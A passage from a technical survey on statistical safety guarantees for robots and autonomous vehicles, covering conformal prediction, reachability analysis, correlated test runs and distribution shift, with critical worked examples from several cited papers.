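Peper and colleagues also test whether the intervals still fit when the environment changes. For each tile, they start with a uniform prior, which treats all sets of estimate probabilities as equally likely, and update it with counts from the new environment. They then draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. The tile's conformance is the share of these sets whose probabilities all fall within the tile's intervals. It measures how strongly the new data and the prior support the model. Unlike a confidence level, it does not describe how often a method would be correct if the data were collected repeatedly.

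They use the median over all tiles as the figure for the whole system, so a robot whose camera fails in one doorway could still score highly. Their theorem is meant for a more cautious version that uses the lowest tile's figure, but even this can be too optimistic, because the system conforms only if every tile does. If 576 tiles each conformed independently with probability 99%, the probability that all of them conformed would be only 0.3%.

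The median separated the environments in the waypoint experiment. It was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the training environment and zero for ten from environments with a biased waypoint estimate. The test was easy because the agent succeeded in at most 51% of runs in the biased environments. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not be certain whether those environments were outside the model.

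### Perception bounds that depend on the state

Conformal inference can bound perception errors without assuming that they are independent from step to step, but the bound has to hold for an entire run. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the bound holds with probability 99.9% at each one. By the union bound, the chance that the error bound fails at least once is at most 100 × 0.1% = 10%, so the guarantee for the run is only 90%. The true probability would be barely higher, at 90.5%, if failures at different steps were independent, but it would be 99.9% if they all occurred in the same runs.

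As with predicted trajectories, a team can avoid this loss by calibrating on the largest error in each run. A 90% guarantee for the whole run then needs nine calibration runs, while a 99.9% guarantee at every step needs 999.

A single limit for the largest error is too loose wherever the network is accurate, so Cleaveland and colleagues let the limit vary over time. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let it vary with the state instead, because perception errors often depend more on the system's position or speed than on how long it has been running.

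They divide the state space into M box-shaped regions. In each region, a run's score is its largest perception error while it is there, and a run that never enters the region can count as having no error. The limit for the region is the score at rank ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α/M)⌉ among k calibration runs. Each region therefore uses α/M of the allowed error probability, however many steps a run spends in it, and the union bound over regions gives

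P(the perception error is within its region's limit at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is over the calibration runs and one new run. Verisig, a program for systems with neural network controllers, then computes reachable sets from the known dynamics, allowing any error within the limit for the current region. A run can leave these sets only if an error has exceeded its limit, so the new run stays inside all of them with probability at least 1 − α.

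The placement of the regions matters, so Waite and colleagues search for a good one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best divisions found so far. The search favours tight limits in regions that runs visit often. It also gives extra weight to the first steps, because an error allowed early enlarges all later reachable sets.

They tested the method on the mountain car with blurred images, using 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to calibrate the limits. With α = 0.05 and seven regions, each limit is the tenth largest of its 1,500 scores. Dividing α among 90 time steps instead would have required at least 1,799 calibration runs to get any finite limit.

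| Limits on perception error | Largest reachable set over 90 steps | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The track is 1.8 units long, so with a single error limit the car could be almost anywhere on half of it. Using more regions makes the computation take longer because when a reachable set overlaps two regions with different error limits, the program must follow each case separately.

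The table applies to starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, but the calibration runs started between −0.55 and −0.45. The 5% error probability is an average over the wider range. A fifth of the runs start in the narrower range, and the error probability for those runs could be as high as 25%. Waite and colleagues also computed the sets for the whole starting range with seven regions, and the 95% guarantee applies to those sets as stated.

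Because the runs use the car's own controller, a new controller requires new calibration runs. The car also received its true velocity, so the experiment tested only errors in position. In the extended version, Geng and colleagues allow regions in several dimensions and divide α unequally among them, which is valid as long as the parts add up to α. They also merge similar cases to make the computation feasible, which makes the sets slightly larger. They report smaller reachable sets than the time-based method for both the mountain car and a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner.

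### A learned model in place of the equations

A team that doesn't have a system's equations of motion can learn a substitute. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues sample complete runs and train a neural network, the surrogate, to predict a run's trajectory from its initial state. They use existing tools to compute a set that contains the surrogate's predictions for every initial state in a given region, then enlarge this set to allow for the surrogate's errors.

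They calibrate the errors separately for each of the n state variables at each of the K time steps. If each limit holds with probability δ, the union bound shows that a new trajectory stays inside the enlarged set throughout with probability at least

1 − nK(1 − δ).

For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 50 time steps, nK is 600. With a 99% guarantee for the whole run, each limit can have an error probability of only 1 in 60,000, so the rank formula needs at least 59,999 calibration runs.

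| Simulated system | State variables × steps | Calibration runs used | Calibration runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another with cruise control | 6 × 50 | 40,000 | 29,999 |
| Quadcopter | 12 × 50 | 40,000 | 59,999 |
| Laubloomis, a standard test problem | 7 × 200 | 160,000 | 139,999 |

Hashemi and colleagues report 99% sets for all three systems, but the quadcopter had too few runs to support that figure. Its 40,000 runs support a guarantee of at most 98.5%, even with every limit set to the largest error in the calibration set. For the other two systems, the formula requires a limit exactly equal to the largest calibration error. Training each surrogate took two hours or more, while computing a reachable set took about ten seconds for the car and at most 94 seconds for Laubloomis.

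Almost all of this data is needed because of the union bound. The group later switched to the largest weighted error of each run, which needs only 99 calibration runs for the same guarantee. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) try to reduce the enlargement further. Errors in different variables often rise and fall together, so a box with one side per variable includes many combinations that never occur. They fit the box more closely using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the errors vary most.

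They also change the surrogate, training several small networks that each predict one segment of the trajectory directly from the initial state. The usual approach of predicting one step at a time lets errors build up over a long run, and a single network for the whole trajectory is slow to train and hard to analyse. Their test systems include the quadcopter and a 27-variable model of a vehicle's powertrain.

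The computed part of the enlarged set includes the surrogate's prediction for every initial state, but the error allowance covers only a run from a randomly drawn initial state. If the surrogate is badly wrong in a corner of the starting region that accounts for 0.5% of runs, a 99% guarantee can hold even though every run from that corner leaves the set.

### Coverage and closeness

A set that contains 99% of trajectories can therefore be far from the full reachable set. Suppose the drone ends 99% of its flights in a corridor, but in the other 1% a gust blows it into a room ten metres away. The corridor has 99% coverage but excludes the room, which the drone can reach.

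Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples are needed to avoid such gaps. Each sample is the endpoint of a deterministic run from an initial state drawn at random from a known set. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true reachable sets, which is the furthest that any point in either set lies from the other set. If this distance is at most r, every reachable state lies within r of the estimate, however improbable that state is.

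This requires some conditions, because any number of samples could miss a thin spike in the reachable set. Liu and colleagues require an initial set without thin spikes or cusps, and a sampling distribution that covers all of it. They also limit how sharply the dynamics can vary with the state. If this limit is L, the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a time T.

The number of samples needed depends on the size of the smallest gap. In the worst case, a ball of radius r among the endpoints corresponds to a ball of radius r/e^(LT) among the initial states. If the initial set has the same volume as a ball of radius R in n dimensions, the smaller ball makes up a fraction (r/(R e^(LT)))^n of it. The team therefore needs roughly (R e^(LT)/r)^n samples to expect one in that ball.

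The paper's lower bound shows that no method can escape this cost for every system. Suppose the number of independent samples N satisfies

N < (R e^(LT) / r)^n × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1).

Then, for any method of estimating the reachable set from the endpoints, some system that meets the conditions has an estimate that is off by more than r with probability greater than δ. The theorem applies when r is small enough relative to the smoothness of the initial set.

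As an example, take R = 1, r = 0.1, L = 1 per second and δ = 0.05. The formula gives these minimum numbers of samples:

| State variables | Reachable set after 1 s | Reachable set after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | about 1,600 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 2.9 billion |
| 12 | 46 trillion | 7 × 10^18 |

A conformal set with 95% coverage needs 19 calibration runs in every row.

A companion theorem gives a number of samples that is always enough for every reachable state to lie within r of the estimate, provided the estimate contains all the sampled endpoints. Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of their growth as r shrinks or T increases, but their constants differ greatly. For two variables and one second, the theorem guarantees that uniform sampling is adequate at 95% confidence only with about 163,000 samples or more, compared with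 the minimum of 213.

The shape of the initial set also matters in practice. In one simulation, points moved horizontally at a speed equal to the square of their horizontal position, so those further to the right spread apart faster. Liu and colleagues estimated the reachable set from a disc and from a star of similar width. The error was larger for the star, because samples easily miss its narrow tips, and more samples eventually did little to reduce it.

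The lower bound describes the worst system in the class, and a particular robot may need fewer samples. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state variables. Judging by how fast the error fell in these simulations, halving it takes about 12 times as many samples for the two-joint arm and 65 times as many for the four-joint arm. The worst-case formula gives factors of 16 and 256.

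They also tried adversarial sampling, which uses the endpoints found so far to choose initial states likely to extend the set. This reduced the factors to about 7 and 23, so higher dimensions were still more demanding. The lower bound does not cover this method, because its samples are not independent.

The limit applies to mapping every reachable state from endpoints alone. The method of Waite and colleagues avoids it by computing the motion from known equations and sampling only the perception errors. Its reachable sets include states that no test run came near, as long as the perception errors stay within their bounds.

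## Checking that the samples represent the system in use

Every bound so far, including those on perception errors, depends on how the team collected its samples. If the flights were not independent, or if conditions in use differ from those in testing, the formulas still produce a number that looks like a correct bound, so the team has to look for these faults in the test plan and the flight log.

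### Runs that fail together

Suppose the drone has made 200 flights without a violation. If the flights were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1.5%. Now suppose the team flew 20 times on each of ten routes, and the outcome depends only on the route, so either all 20 flights on a route have a violation or none do. There are then only ten independent results, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

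Most test programmes lie in between. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs in a group are. It is 0 if two flights on the same route are no more alike than flights on different routes, and 1 if flights on the same route always end the same way. With m flights per route, n flights provide roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 200 flights to about 69 and raises the bound to about 4.2%. This calculation is approximate, but the 26% bound holds for any ρ, provided the ten routes are independent draws from the routes the drone will fly.

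Failures that cluster on one route suggest that the flights are not independent. If three of the 200 flights had violated the specification and the flights were independent, all three violations would fall on the same route less than 1% of the time. If the log contains no violations, the team can use the robustness values instead. The team measures how much the average value differs between routes, then shuffles the route labels many times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the shuffled labels rarely produce differences as large as the real ones, flights on the same route resemble each other.

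The 1.5% bound still holds for a narrower claim about the average failure probability on the ten routes tested. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the failure probabilities on these routes, let p̄ be their average, and suppose that flights are independent once their routes are fixed. The chance of 200 clean flights is then the product of the ten terms (1 − pᵢ)^20, which is never more than (1 − p̄)^200. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p̄ is at most 1.5%. This may be enough for a delivery company that will only fly those ten routes, but a company that will fly anywhere in the city needs to test more routes. Testing 200 routes once each takes no more flying time than testing ten routes 20 times each.

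Flights can be grouped by more than their route. Flights on the same day share the weather, and flights with the same battery or camera share its defects. The log should record the route, day, battery and camera for each flight, because otherwise nobody can check for these groups later.

### Tuning on the calibration flights

A team that changes the drone's controller has to run new flights, because the old ones tested the old controller. If it changes only a predictor or an alarm threshold, it can recompute everything from the existing log, so it is more tempted to reuse the data.

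In the extreme case, a predictor with enough parameters memorises the calibration flights. Its errors on them are all zero, so the conformal margin is also zero and the bound implies that the predictor will be perfect on the next flight. Milder tuning on the calibration flights also makes the margin too small, but by less.

Vincent and colleagues warn against keeping the best of several bounds, which causes a similar problem even when each bound comes from its own flights. Suppose the team tests 20 controller settings with 200 flights each and reports the Clopper-Pearson bound for the setting with the fewest violations. If every setting has a true violation rate of 3%, any single bound has a 1.6% chance of being below 3%, but the lowest of the 20 has a 28% chance.

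A few fresh flights under the original test conditions can reveal the reuse. A bound that covers 95% of flights would miss five or more of 20 fresh flights only 0.3% of the time. If the bound misses that many, the likely cause is reuse or an unlucky calibration set. If it holds under test conditions but fails in use, the conditions have changed.

The usual precaution is to use a separate data set for each step. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, trained a model of a quadcopter on 40,000 simulated trajectories, used another 2,000 to adjust the weights of the model's errors, and computed the final margin from a further 10,000. A team with only 200 flights could tune on 100 and calibrate on the other 100, or it could list a few candidate thresholds in advance and divide the error probability among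 them.

### How much a different distribution can cost

Careful sampling in a simulator shows only how the drone behaves in that simulator. To say what the result means on a real street, the team needs to measure how much the distribution in the simulator differs from the one on the street.

The simplest measure of the difference between the distributions in testing and in use is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. If it is 0.03, no event's probability differs by more than three percentage points between testing and use. A bound that covers 95% of simulated flights therefore covers at least 92% of real ones, and an upper limit of 3.8% on the failure probability in testing becomes 6.8% in use.

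The team can restore the 95% by aiming higher in the simulator. With k calibration runs, an error probability δ and a total variation distance of at most ε, it uses the score at rank

⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

For the drone's original log of 200 flights, with three violations, and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Largest shift allowed (ε) | Rank | Bound on the next robustness value | Fewest flights for any bound |
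|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191 | 0.12 m | 19 |
| 0.01 | 193 | 0.09 m | 24 |
| 0.02 | 195 | 0.06 m | 33 |
| 0.03 | 197 | 0.03 m | 49 |
| 0.04 | 199 | −0.11 m | 99 |
| 0.05 | none | none | no number is enough |

The last row has no bound because a shift of 0.05 could consist entirely of flights worse than any in the simulator, and more simulation cannot rule that out.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, add this correction to the monitor that predicts a violation during a run. Each sample is a whole trajectory from the design distribution D₀, and the new trajectory comes from a different distribution D. They use a general result by Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi (2020) that works with any f-divergence, a family of measures of the form

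D_f(D, D₀) = the average, over trajectories drawn from D₀, of f(D/D₀).

Here D/D₀ is the ratio of a trajectory's likelihood in use to its likelihood in testing, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance.

The method needs to know how far coverage can fall. If an event has probability β in testing, let g(β) be the lowest probability it can have under any distribution within the limit ε. This is the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which

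β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

The engineer uses a simple computer search to find the coverage β at which g(β) = 1 − δ, then takes the score at rank ⌈(k + 1)β⌉. For total variation, g(β) = β − ε, which gives the rank formula above. The result is again marginal, so the probability is over the calibration runs from D₀ and one new run from D.

The limit can apply to the scores alone. Each score is computed from a trajectory, so two distributions of scores can't be further apart than the distributions of trajectories they come from.

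The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(z) = z ln z, which penalises trajectories that are much more likely in use than in testing. With a limit on this divergence, a finite bound is always possible if there are enough runs. With a limit of 0.01, a 95% bound for the drone needs rank 196, which gives 0.05 m. With a limit of 0.1, it needs about 370 flights. However, limiting this divergence is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any event in use that was impossible in the simulator, such as a collision with a bird if the simulator has no birds.

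### What the correction achieved in simulation

Zhao and colleagues first tested the correction on the altitude of a simulated F-16. They added random noise to one recorded trajectory, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the design distribution and 3.5 feet for the distribution in use. The target was 80% coverage, and they allowed for a total variation distance of 0.142 between the two distributions, which raised the coverage required in the design distribution to 94.2%. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration trajectories each, the direct method, which bounds the error in the robustness value, reached 80% coverage only with the correction.

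The indirect method, which bounds the errors in the predicted states, reached 80% even without it, because its bounds were already conservative. Zhao and colleagues had also replaced the union bound over time steps with a single score for the largest scaled error, which saves data and lets the method tolerate a larger shift. With the union bound, each of H time steps has an error probability of δ/H, and the total variation distance must be smaller than that. For δ = 0.05 and 200 steps, the distance would have to be less than 0.00025.

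In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector and put it down, moving slowly whenever the box was near the inspector. The box started at a random point in a 20 cm square. To shift the distribution, the team moved the square by 1 cm in each direction. The team excluded failed grasps. With the target again at 80%, the team allowed for a shift of 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect one. Both versions of the indirect method exceeded the target.

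These limits are too small for the trajectories. The two squares overlap on 90% of their area, so the starting positions alone differ by a total variation distance of about 0.10. The guarantee can still hold, because 0.051 and 0.076 are estimates for the scores, and the proof uses only the scores. But the stated assumption about trajectories fails even for a box that moves by 1 cm.

Hashemi and colleagues apply the same correction to the margin they add around the set of a neural network's predictions. The margin comes from the largest weighted error in each calibration run. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, a union bound would instead have to cover 1,200 separate errors, and an 80% guarantee would hold only for a shift of less than 0.00017.

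To create the shift, they increased the noise in the simulator. The table shows how often the network's errors stayed within the margin, and how often the whole trajectory stayed in the enlarged set:

| System and guarantee | Estimated shift | Errors within margin, uncorrected | Errors within margin, corrected | Trajectory in set, uncorrected | Trajectory in set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
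| Quadcopter, 80% | 0.145 | 70.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter, 70% | 0.240 | 49.6% | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Unstable oscillator, 77% | 0.209 | 55.7% | 95.9% | 56.5% | 95.9% |

For the quadcopter, the correction did not change the final result, because the computed set already contained every test trajectory. The oscillator started from a tiny region, so its set had little margin, and the uncorrected guarantee failed badly.

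The oscillator also shows that the loss of coverage depends on which errors the shift changes. The uncorrected margin lost about 21 percentage points of coverage, the most a shift of that size can cause. The corrected margin, set for 99.5% coverage in the original simulator, lost less than four points, because the extra noise turned many small errors into moderate ones but pushed few beyond the larger margin. The correction must allow for the worst case, so it can be much too cautious.

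### Where the size of the shift could come from

In both papers, the researchers could estimate ε because they had built the shifted system themselves. Zhao and colleagues compared 800 trajectories of the arm from each distribution, and Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000. A team with that many runs of the real system would not need the correction, because it could calibrate on those runs directly, and an 80% conformal bound needs only four. Zhao and colleagues say that their estimates are for validating the method, and that in practice an engineer can treat ε as a tuning parameter.

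The true distance between two distributions can also be larger than the estimate. Estimates are noisy: if two samples of 800 points each come from the same distribution and are sorted into 20 equally likely bins, chance alone makes them differ by a total variation distance of about 0.09 on average. Zhao and colleagues smooth their samples into continuous curves, which removes some of this noise but can hide real differences.

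Knowing what changed gives a more reliable limit on the total variation distance. Suppose the team never tested the drone in rain, it rains during at most 3% of deliveries, and dry flights in use follow the test distribution. The distance is then at most 0.03, however badly the drone flies in rain. If only the inputs to a correct simulator have changed, the old and new trajectory distributions are at most as far apart as the old and new input distributions. For the robot arm, this limit is 0.10, and finding it takes no runs.

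Neither argument covers errors in the simulator's physics, and total variation can be a poor measure of these errors. If every real flight passes obstacles exactly 2 cm closer than its simulated counterpart, the real and simulated flights may have no trajectories in common, so the total variation distance could be 1. Yet the team could correct for the error by subtracting 2 cm from the bound. Hashemi and colleagues use f-divergences to quantify a shift, but they mention the Wasserstein distance as another option. It measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

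If the team cannot defend a value for ε, it can report the largest shift for which its claim still holds. The drone's 95% bound stays above zero up to a total variation distance of 0.03, and a customer can judge whether the simulator is that close to real use. Real flights are a partial check, but if 20 flights all meet the bound, the team can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the bound's coverage in use is at least 86%.

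### Weighting and adapting instead

If the team knows how the mix of conditions has changed, it can use weighted conformal prediction instead of assuming the worst case. This method gives each calibration run a weight equal to the probability of its conditions in use divided by their probability in testing.

Suppose the test plan called for 20% of flights in wind, so 40 of the drone's 200 test flights were in wind and 160 in calm air, but half of all deliveries will be in wind. Each windy flight gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each calm flight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The next flight also gets a weight, and the method assigns it an infinite score because its result is unknown. If the next flight is windy, the total weight is 202.5, and at most 5% of that, or 10.1, may lie above the bound. The next flight uses 2.5 of this, which leaves 7.6 for calibration flights. If the four worst flights were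 all in wind, the team can leave out three of them, and the bound falls from 0.12 m to 0.03 m.

The 95% guarantee then holds when the calibration flights come from the old mix and the new flight comes from the new one. It requires the exact weights and a drone that behaves in wind as it did in the windy tests. Weighting cannot help with conditions that the team never tested, because no calibration flight represents them. By a common rule of thumb, the 200 weighted flights provide about as much information as 128 unweighted ones.

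Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of the shift, but it must learn the result of each prediction soon afterwards. It starts with an error level a₁ and updates it after each prediction:

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the prediction region and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the error level, which enlarges the next region. If the level falls to zero or below, the region covers everything, so another miss is impossible. The level therefore never falls below −γ. Adding up the updates gives

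number of misses in T predictions ≤ αT + (a₁ + γ)/γ.

With α = a₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, at most 56 of the first 1,000 predictions are misses. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose.

However, the misses can cluster. After 300 predictions without a miss, the error level has risen to 0.20, and 22 misses in a row are then possible. A region that covers everything also leaves a planner no safe route, so the planner must stop.

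| Method | What the team must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | An upper limit on the size of the shift | Coverage for the next run under any shift within the limit |
| Weighted | The exact change in the mix of conditions | Coverage for the next run under that change |
| Adaptive | The outcome of each past prediction | A limit on the average miss rate over many predictions |

### When the system causes the shift

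A planner can invalidate its own calibration by changing how the people around it move. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and the guarantee for their planner, which steers a robot among pedestrians, depends on that assumption. But people may step aside for a robot, stop to look at it or hurry past, and the prediction errors then depend on the planner.

Even data collected with the robot present may no longer represent the system once the planner changes. Suppose people react less to a robot that keeps its distance, so that the true 95% limit on the prediction error is 0.6 − 0.5C metres when the planner uses a margin of C metres (an invented formula). A team that calibrates with no margin finds a limit of 0.6 m. It sets the margin to 0.6 m, people react less, and the next calibration finds a limit of 0.3 m. If the team then reduces the margin to 0.3 m, people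 react more strongly and the true limit rises to 0.45 m.

In this example, repeated calibration settles at 0.4 m, where the margin and the limit agree. If people reacted more than one-for-one to changes in the margin, the values could swing back and forth without settling. It is safer to fix a margin, run the planner with it, and keep it only if the new errors are small enough. The team can start with a generous margin and reduce it in steps, dividing the error probability among the steps it plans to try.

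Robust conformal prediction can help if reactions are rare. If at most 3% of runs contain a pedestrian who would have walked differently under the old planner, the total variation distance is at most 0.03. The team would have to justify the 3% bound, for example by comparing how people walk with and without the robot.

The most direct check is to freeze the finished planner and count violations in new, independent runs. If 59 runs produce no violations, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below 5%, however people reacted to the robot. The people in those runs must react as people will in use, which rules out simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot. If the public later grows used to the robot and walks closer to it, the count no longer applies. Only monitoring in service, such as the cost-based test of Farid and colleagues, could reveal that change.

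### A guarantee about a resampled data set

A sampling method can also produce a result that describes the data set instead of the system. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) use recent camera images to predict the probability that a system will be safe a certain number of steps later. They test this on a simulated racing car that must stay on its track and a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright.

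They sort held-out image sequences into bins of equal size. From each bin they draw N samples with replacement and record the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of samples that were safe. They repeat this M times and take the gap at rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the error bound, with α = 0.05.

The rank argument is correct, but the new item it covers is another set of N samples from the same bin. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the binned data set. They can make M as large as they like without collecting new images, but doing so gives them no more information about the car.

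Suppose a bin holds only 20 samples, all safe, each with a predicted safety probability of 99%. Every resample is also 100% safe, so every gap and the error bound are one percentage point. But under the Clopper-Pearson calculation, the same 20 samples are compatible with a true safety probability as low as 86%.

The actual bins were much larger. The racing car had 60,000 samples for this step, so each of ten bins would hold 6,000. If those samples were independent, the observed share of safe ones would typically be within about 1.3 percentage points of the true share. The resampling bound may be adequate in practice, especially if N is much smaller than the bin, because small resamples vary more than the bin itself does. Samples from the same drive could still be far less informative than the same number of independent samples.

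The bounds performed well on separate test data:

| System | Coverage, 2023 | Coverage, 2025 | Average error bound, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 97.74% ± 3.46% | 96.24% ± 4.75% | 0.092 |
| Cart and pole | 95.91% ± 6.65% | 96.09% ± 5.71% | 0.041 |
| Small physical car | not tested | 98.52% ± 3.76% | 0.063 (2025 only) |

The averages exceed the 95% target. If the ± figures are standard deviations, some individual results must have fallen below 95%, because values between 95% and 100% cannot have a standard deviation as large as 3.46 points.

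The 2025 figures come from the successor paper, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), which adds a camera-driven model car on a two-lane track. The resampling procedure and its guarantee are unchanged. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin state that every sample comes from an independent trajectory, which would answer the concern about shared drives. For the physical car, that would mean a separate drive for every sample, and the team labelled more than 10,000 images, so it is hard to see how the statement could be literally true there.

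In 2023, Mao and colleagues resampled both the training and the test data to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples. The 2025 paper mentions this only for the training data. The difference matters because probabilities calibrated on balanced data are wrong when safe and unsafe situations are not equally common in use. If 95% of situations in use are safe, an image with a 50% chance of being safe in a balanced set has a 95% chance in use.

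The successor also deals with a shift that the predictor itself creates. Some predictors generate an image of the future and then classify it as safe or unsafe, but the generated images are distorted in ways that real ones are not. The new method makes several altered versions of each generated image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast. It then adjusts the classifier slightly, without using labels, so that it gives a consistent and confident answer across all the versions.

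On 500 strongly distorted images per system, the adjustment reduced the share of unsafe situations that the network classified as safe from 53% to 7% for the racing car, from 22% to 17% for the cart and pole, and from 18% to 9% for the physical car. On ordinary images, this share rose by less than one percentage point. The error bounds apply to the adjusted network only if the team used the same adjustment when computing them, because rewarding confident answers could make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

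Mao and colleagues rely on the error bounds to handle trajectories unlike any in the training data, and expect the bounds to widen as the predictor becomes less certain. But the width for each bin is fixed at calibration, so an unfamiliar scene gets a wider interval only if its predicted probability falls in a bin with a larger error bound. A confident but wrong prediction may fall in a bin with a small error bound.
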